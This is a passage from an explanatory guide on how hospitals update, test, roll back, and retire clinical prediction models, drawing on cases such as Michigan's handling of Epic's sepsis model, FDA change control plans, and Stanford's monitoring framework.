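- **Train on patients whose care the model did not guide.** This is the holdout set that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose. The amount of data it must supply depends on the update. If the lung transplant results are a guide, an intercept shift needs about 60 events and a refit of 15 values needs about 480. At an event rate of 5.8%, that means holding out about 1,000 patients for the shift and about 8,300 for the refit.
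- **Keep the old data.** In Adam and colleagues' simulations, refitting on the past year alone was one of the worst strategies. False positives rose least when the team kept the original training data in every update. That data comes from before anyone used the model, so its labels are clean, but it also gets older each year.
- **Remove suspect records.** Adam and colleagues also reduced the rise in false positives by discarding records that the model had probably mislabelled. The risk is that a team throws out many of the sickest patients, since those are the ones the model flags.
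- **Record who was affected.** Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that Vaid recommends a system for tracking every patient whose care a prediction influenced. A MedLog record can do this if it includes the clinician's response.

### Testing an update before release

An update is a new model, even if it has the same name, so it should pass a test before clinicians see its output.

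1. **Score both versions on recent patients whom neither saw in training.** If the training data end in March, the test could cover April to June. All of a patient's stays should be on the same side of the split. The paired method described earlier then gives the difference between the versions, and the team should also check calibration. The test records carry the effects of the old version's alerts, so patients from a holdout set or a silent run are better if the hospital has them.
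2. **Choose the alert threshold again.** The old threshold can produce a very different number of alerts with the new version. The team should set it on the test patients and count alerts per nurse per shift.
3. **Check patient groups and rare conditions.** Guan and colleagues warn of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model that learns from new data loses what it knew about rare conditions or particular groups of patients. Such a loss barely moves an overall AUROC. A fixed set of past cases that every new version must still catch is a cheap safeguard.
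4. **Measure how much the new version contradicts the old one.** Doctors learn when they can rely on a model. An update that is better on average may still fail where the old version was right.

*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) proposes a measure for the last check. It takes every pair of one patient with the event and one without it, keeps the pairs that the old version ranked correctly, and calculates the share that the new version also ranks correctly. In the paper's example, 11 patients make 30 such pairs. The old version ranks 26 correctly and the new one 28, but the new version gets one of the original 26 wrong, so its compatibility is 25/26, or 96%.

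The lowest possible compatibility, if the new version's AUROC is at least as high as the old one's, is

(AUROC of old + AUROC of new − 1) / AUROC of old.

An update that raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82 could still reverse more than a fifth of the patient pairs that the old version ranked correctly, because the minimum score is 0.62 / 0.80, or 77.5%. Recalibration with a positive slope always scores 100% because it keeps every patient in the same order, which is another reason to try it first.

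Ötles and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for lost compatibility. On a public set of intensive care records, this raised compatibility by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) with no significant loss of AUROC. The gain is modest, and they did not test whether clinicians noticed it. The measure weights all pairs equally, so someone should still read the charts of patients whose risk changed most.

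After these checks, the hospital can release the update in stages, starting with one or two wards. One ward won't produce enough events to measure accuracy, since estimating sensitivity to within 5 percentage points can take more than 200 cases, but it will reveal broken feeds, failed runs and unexpected numbers of alerts. If a ward that normally gets 10 alerts a day gets 25 on the first day, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the team should stop and investigate.

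Clinicians also need to know when a model changes. The American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator shows a banner about recent updates and a request to report concerns. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suspect that a banner is not enough when a model is heavily revised or returns to use after a pause.

Before updating a model, the team should decide what result would make it roll back to the old version, and who can make that decision at night or on a weekend. It should keep the old version running silently for the first few months after the update, as Wong and colleagues' four health systems did with version 1 of the sepsis model. The team can then switch back if it needs to, and can compare the two versions' scores on the same patients. A rollback also has to restore the old threshold, alert rules and input mappings, because the old model may not work properly with the new ones.

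### Changes the hospital does not control

A hospital that built its own model can use every option in the first table, but one that bought its model often can't. Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that licences may forbid local recalibration or retraining, and vendors may not document their training well enough for a hospital to attempt it. The hospital may still be able to fix its data feeds, change the threshold or pause the model, and it can press the vendor for a new version. Before signing the contract, a team should settle these rights, how much notice the vendor will give of an update, and how long the old version will stay available.

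Vendor updates need the same acceptance test as the hospital's own, because a new version may do worse on the hospital's patients even if it does better on the vendor's.

Language models raise a further difficulty, because the supplier may withdraw the old version. Guan and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 behaved differently on several tasks between versions, and GPT-4 became worse at following instructions. A prompt that the hospital adjusted for one version may work less well with the next. The hospital should ask for a fixed, dated version where the supplier offers one, and keep a set of charts with answers that clinicians have checked. Before a switch, it can compare the two versions on those charts, using the repeated runs described earlier.

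The set of charts has to be large enough to reveal rare errors. If a new version makes no mistakes on a question across 60 charts, the number of patients in the San Diego pilot, its true error rate on that question could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 charts without a mistake. If the supplier will remove the old version, the hospital can't roll back to it and needs a plan for returning to manual work.

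The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical AI as medical devices, and a manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

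The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a scan-reading model each year on new images if its sensitivity stays above a stated limit. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

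An FDA-authorised plan for changing a model doesn't show that a retrained version will work on a hospital's own patients. Under such a plan, the company can release a retrained version without a new FDA review, and may have tested it elsewhere. The hospital should ask for the list of authorised changes and their limits, and run its own acceptance test on each new version. If the hospital refits an authorised device itself, it is no longer using the version that the FDA reviewed. FDA device rules don't cover purely administrative software, such as a model that predicts missed appointments, so the contract and the hospital's own tests are the main protection for those tools.

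## When should a model be retired?

A hospital may have to retire a model that still works as designed. It can have four reasons for retiring one: the model is unsafe, a better one exists, the model is no longer needed, or its benefit no longer covers its cost. Each reason shows up in different records.

| Reason | Records that reveal it | How quickly to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Failed runs, jumps in the number of alerts, missed cases, staff reports of harm | The same day, everywhere |
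| A better model exists | Both models' scores for the same patients | At a planned switch |
| The need has passed | What staff did after each output, and what they would have done anyway | In stages |
| Cost exceeds benefit | Staff time per alert, the share of alerts that told staff something new, fees | Before the contract renews |

A team can call a model unsafe before any patient is injured. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, notes that 2025 guidance on AI in hospitals counts unsafe recommendations, degraded performance and near misses as patient safety events.

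It is harder to judge whether a model still justifies the staff time it takes, because its accuracy can stay the same while its benefit shrinks. Suppose a sepsis model triggers 1,200 alerts a month and a nurse spends five minutes on each, for a total of 100 hours. If 20 of those alerts concern septic patients whom nobody had yet suspected, the hospital spends five hours of nursing time per patient found. If doctors get quicker at recognising sepsis and only five alerts concern such patients, it spends 20 hours per patient, although the PPV may not have changed. A team can calculate this only if its log records whether the clinician already suspected sepsis at the time of each alert.

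### Models that hospitals no longer needed

By 2022, the AI committee at UW Health in Wisconsin had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment across nine applications, as Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) report in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. They use "retirement" only for a model that worked but that the hospital no longer needed. Removal for errors or poor performance is a separate category, and the count gives no figure for it, so the two retirements don't show how often models fail.

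One of the retired models predicted which days one hospital would have many emergency patients, so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As the average number of patients grew, the hospital put more doctors on the regular rota and no longer needed the call-in shift or the model.

Accuracy figures would not have revealed this, and the PPV could even have improved. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a PPV of 31% if one day in ten is busy and 86% if six in ten are, but in the second case the hospital needs the extra doctor on most days anyway. It is more useful to record how often a prediction changed the rota.

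More recent reports give examples of removals but not totals. *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, from Becker's Hospital Review, quotes executives at eight health systems, four of which had dropped AI tools or pilots.

- FMOL Health in Louisiana ended a contract for a billing tool before go-live, because installing it was much more complex than the vendor had said.
- Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual assistant that directed patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when better options were available.
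- City of Hope in California stopped using a commercial documentation tool over privacy and security concerns and built its own.
- Mahaska Health in Iowa gave up stand-alone pilots that Epic was likely to duplicate.

None of the four described a model that had become less accurate over time. John Muir Health in California kept several disappointing pilots because the vendors were still improving them and staff needed time to adopt them. Those can be good reasons to wait, but only with a date by which the results must improve.

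### Michigan switches off its sepsis alerts

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, write in the letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising spurious alerts.

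*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives a second account, in which the hospital acted three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission because nurses reported too many alerts. The study, which is the source of the 43% rise in alerts mentioned earlier, compared the weeks before and after the first case across 24 hospitals. Alerts rose from 953 a day among 10,159 patients three weeks before the first case to 1,363 a day among 6,634 patients three weeks after.

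Cancelled operations explain only part of the change. If they had removed only patients without alerts, there would still have been 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients, or 14%, but the actual share was 21%. More of the remaining patients must have crossed the alert threshold, either because they were sicker or because the model scored COVID-19 patients too high. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear from their figures which explanation is right.

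The hospital had reason to act without knowing which was right, because nurses said the number of alerts was unsustainable, and a response designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit COVID-19 patients even when the alert is correct. Wong and colleagues conclude that any health system using AI alerts must be able to assess and disable them quickly.

A team can check alert counts every day because they don't require outcome labels. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert rose from its usual 9% to 11% in the second week after the first case, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. If Michigan's figures were similar to this average, a rule requiring a review when the share reached one and a half times its usual level would have triggered one in the third week, just before Michigan acted.

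The switch-off was temporary, although Finlayson and colleagues use the word "decommission". In late 2021 the committee's chair described an alert threshold of 6 as current practice, as Piatek reported for Michigan Medicine in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The model kept triggering alerts until the hospital moved to version 2 in late 2024. The published accounts do not describe any test the model had to pass before its alerts returned.

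### Why hospitals keep old models

A June 2021 study of nearly 30,000 Michigan patients found that version 1 of Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic released version 2 in 2022, but Michigan didn't switch until more than three years after the study.

Many others had not switched at all. In August 2025, by Epic's figures, 95 organisations used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1. Wong and colleagues found version 2 more accurate at all four of their health systems, but a hospital might have several reasons to hold back:

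- A small organisation may not have the staff to fit version 2 to its own patients and find the right alert threshold.
- Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so it can miss early cases.
- Version 2 predicts Sepsis-3, a definition that did not exist when Epic built version 1. A hospital that tracks sepsis by another definition would have to change its reports or accept a mismatch.
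- Staff would still get several false alerts for each true one.
- Wong and colleagues did not test whether version 2 reduces deaths, so the benefit of the switch to patients is uncertain.

These reasons not to adopt version 2 don't justify keeping version 1, which a hospital should run only if it does better than no alerts. A hospital that treats rejecting version 2 as a decision to keep version 1 can run a poor model for years because the replacement is inconvenient.

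Often nobody is responsible for asking whether a model should be retired. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions monitored their models ad hoc. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that the centre had monitored nothing five years earlier, and that it started by checking each model once a year. Managers may also keep an old model because they could be blamed for the next missed case if they removed its alerts, while few people are blamed for keeping alerts that everyone ignores.

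### Stanford's framework and an example plan

Before a model goes live, Stanford Health Care's monitoring framework makes someone responsible for deciding when to retire it. Keyes and colleagues published the framework in December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. It covers both traditional models and generative AI, and has three parts.

*System integrity* covers whether the model is running, whether it produces errors, and whether changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT have affected it. *Performance* covers whether it is still accurate as care and input data change. *Impact* covers whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each model's plan specifies the metrics, the review dates, the person who must act and the action to take (see the first section).

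A model's impact needs to be measured separately from its accuracy. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* describes a tool for finding narrowed arteries, usually in the legs. The model flags a patient, someone asks about symptoms, the primary care doctor gets a notice and may refer the patient to a vascular clinic, and the clinic tests blood flow. If the model flagged 1,000 patients and ten reached the clinic, it would have little impact however accurate it was. Counting patients at each step would show where the rest dropped out.

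The plan also needs a regular paired comparison, because monitoring one model can't show whether a better one exists. The next table shows an invented plan for a hospital that runs version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. Each hospital would choose its own limits.

| Metric and review date | Who acts | Pause the alerts if | Retire the model if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scheduled scores that arrive, daily | IT lead | Below 90% for a day | Nobody can repair the feed within 60 days, or the vendor ends support |
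| Share of patients with an alert, daily | Nursing lead | Twice the usual share for three days | The cause is permanent and no threshold brings the workload within limits |
| Safety reports, as they arrive | Patient safety officer | The model contributed to one serious event | The investigation finds a fault that nobody can fix |
| PPV and sensitivity, monthly | Data scientist | Sensitivity is clearly below 50% | The model fails the go-live limits after one repair and a new silent run |
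| Share of alerts that led to a new test, treatment or bedside visit, quarterly | Lead sepsis doctor | No pause | Below 5% for two quarters, despite a change to the workflow |
| Net benefit against a candidate, yearly | AI committee | No pause | The candidate gains at least 5 per 1,000 visits |

The PPV in the fourth row has to be the corrected figure described earlier, or the hospital could retire the model for working.

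One person should be able to pause a model immediately, but retiring it can wait for a committee. Yousef and colleagues recommend setting separate warning and stop thresholds and, where warranted, revalidating a suspended pathology tool before it returns to use. A pause also needs an end date, so that it can't turn into a retirement that nobody decided on. In this plan, the committee would have 60 days to restore the alerts or retire the model.

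### Switching off safely

A hospital should turn off an unsafe model on every ward at once. In the other three cases, it has time to withdraw the alerts in stages, a few wards at a time and in random order, like a stepped-wedge trial in reverse. The wards that still have alerts then serve as a comparison group.

The team should watch a quick, common outcome as well as deaths. Suppose 70% of sepsis patients get antibiotics within three hours while the alerts are on. By the sample-size formula from the section on trials, detecting a drop to 60% takes about 350 sepsis patients in each group, while detecting a rise in deaths from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, so it could detect the drop in about two months but would need nearly two years to detect the rise in deaths. Comparing whole wards takes even more patients.

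After hiding a model's alerts, the hospital should keep scoring patients silently, because the hidden scores can show whether the alerts had been helping. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, treatment after alerts cut the PPV from 40% to 20%. If the PPV climbed back towards 40% once the alerts were hidden, the alerts had probably been preventing events, and the hospital should restore them. If it stayed at 20%, the alerts probably had not been preventing events. The team should count deaths or transfers to intensive care as the events, since an alert can itself lead to a sepsis label. Silent scoring costs money and may need the vendor's agreement, so three months is a sensible limit for most models.

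When a hospital retires a model, it should tell the people who rely on the alerts, because clinicians who are used to the model may take the absence of an alert as good news. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists who relied too much on a computer aid for reading mammograms became worse at spotting disease. Before switching the model off, the hospital should restart whatever the model replaced, such as sepsis screening by nurses. For the next few weeks, it should display the switch-off date and the replacement method where the score used to appear. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, a European framework for AI that hospitals build themselves, includes decommissioning as a step in each system's life and gives the system's owner a key role in communicating with staff.

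After a model is retired, a protocol may still tell nurses to act on a score above 25, or another model may still use the score as an input. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that withdrawn systems continue to influence behaviour and decisions, and proposes a protocol for tracing this influence. Its indicators still need validation, but a hospital can easily search its order sets, protocols and other models for the retired score. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, written for public health agencies, adds that an agency should plan what happens to the data and write down the lessons. A hospital should keep the logs, the final version number and the threshold so that it can reconstruct an alert if a patient complains years later.

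### Expiry dates and small hospitals

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) proposes "sunset" clauses, under which a model's approval lapses unless it passes a new validation. It also calls for a plan for removing the model safely, which a hospital would need if the vendor stopped supporting it.

A sunset clause counters inertia by switching a model off on a set date unless someone makes the case for keeping it. At UW Health, a subcommittee for each model meets on a fixed schedule, but the model stays on unless someone acts. Under a sunset clause, a hospital still running version 1 of Epic's model would have to explain every year or two why it was better than no alerts.

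Re-approving every model each year takes a lot of staff time. If a full re-approval took 40 hours (an invented figure), a hospital with 20 models would need 800 hours a year, nearly half of one person's working time. Mayo Clinic has more than 500 AI models (Becker's Hospital Review, *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic’s more than 500 AI models*), and 500 re-approvals would take 20,000 hours. A committee with too many reviews may also approve every model without examining it. If 100 of the 500 models had a full review every year and the others had an eight-hour review every three years, the total would fall to about 5,000 hours a year.

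Expiry dates on approvals are worth the effort for models used to prompt treatment or allocate scarce care. For a model that predicts missed appointments, a scheduled review is enough. A warning 60 days before expiry, followed by a staged withdrawal if nobody responds, prevents a useful model from being switched off overnight because a committee missed a meeting. If nobody responds within 60 days, the model has no owner, which is a reason to remove it.

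The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organisations that give each model three owners: a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. It also says most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Keyes and colleagues list the cost for poorer health systems as an open problem with their framework.

A small hospital can do the parts of monitoring that need no data scientist. The record system can count failed runs and alerts automatically. Once a year, a doctor can read the charts of 30 randomly chosen patients with alerts. If the model's true PPV were 10%, the chance that all 30 alerts were false would be only 4%, so 30 false alerts are good evidence that its PPV is below the 10% minimum in the example go-live rule. A small hospital sees too few cases to estimate sensitivity, so it has to pool its records with those of similar hospitals or rely on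 their results.

The best way to reduce review work is to run fewer models. Mahaska, which has one hospital, now puts every new tool through a formal intake process and avoids products that its record system is likely to include anyway. With five models instead of 20, a yearly expiry date would require 200 hours of review a year at the same invented rate of 40 hours per model, and less if only the sepsis alert needed the full review.
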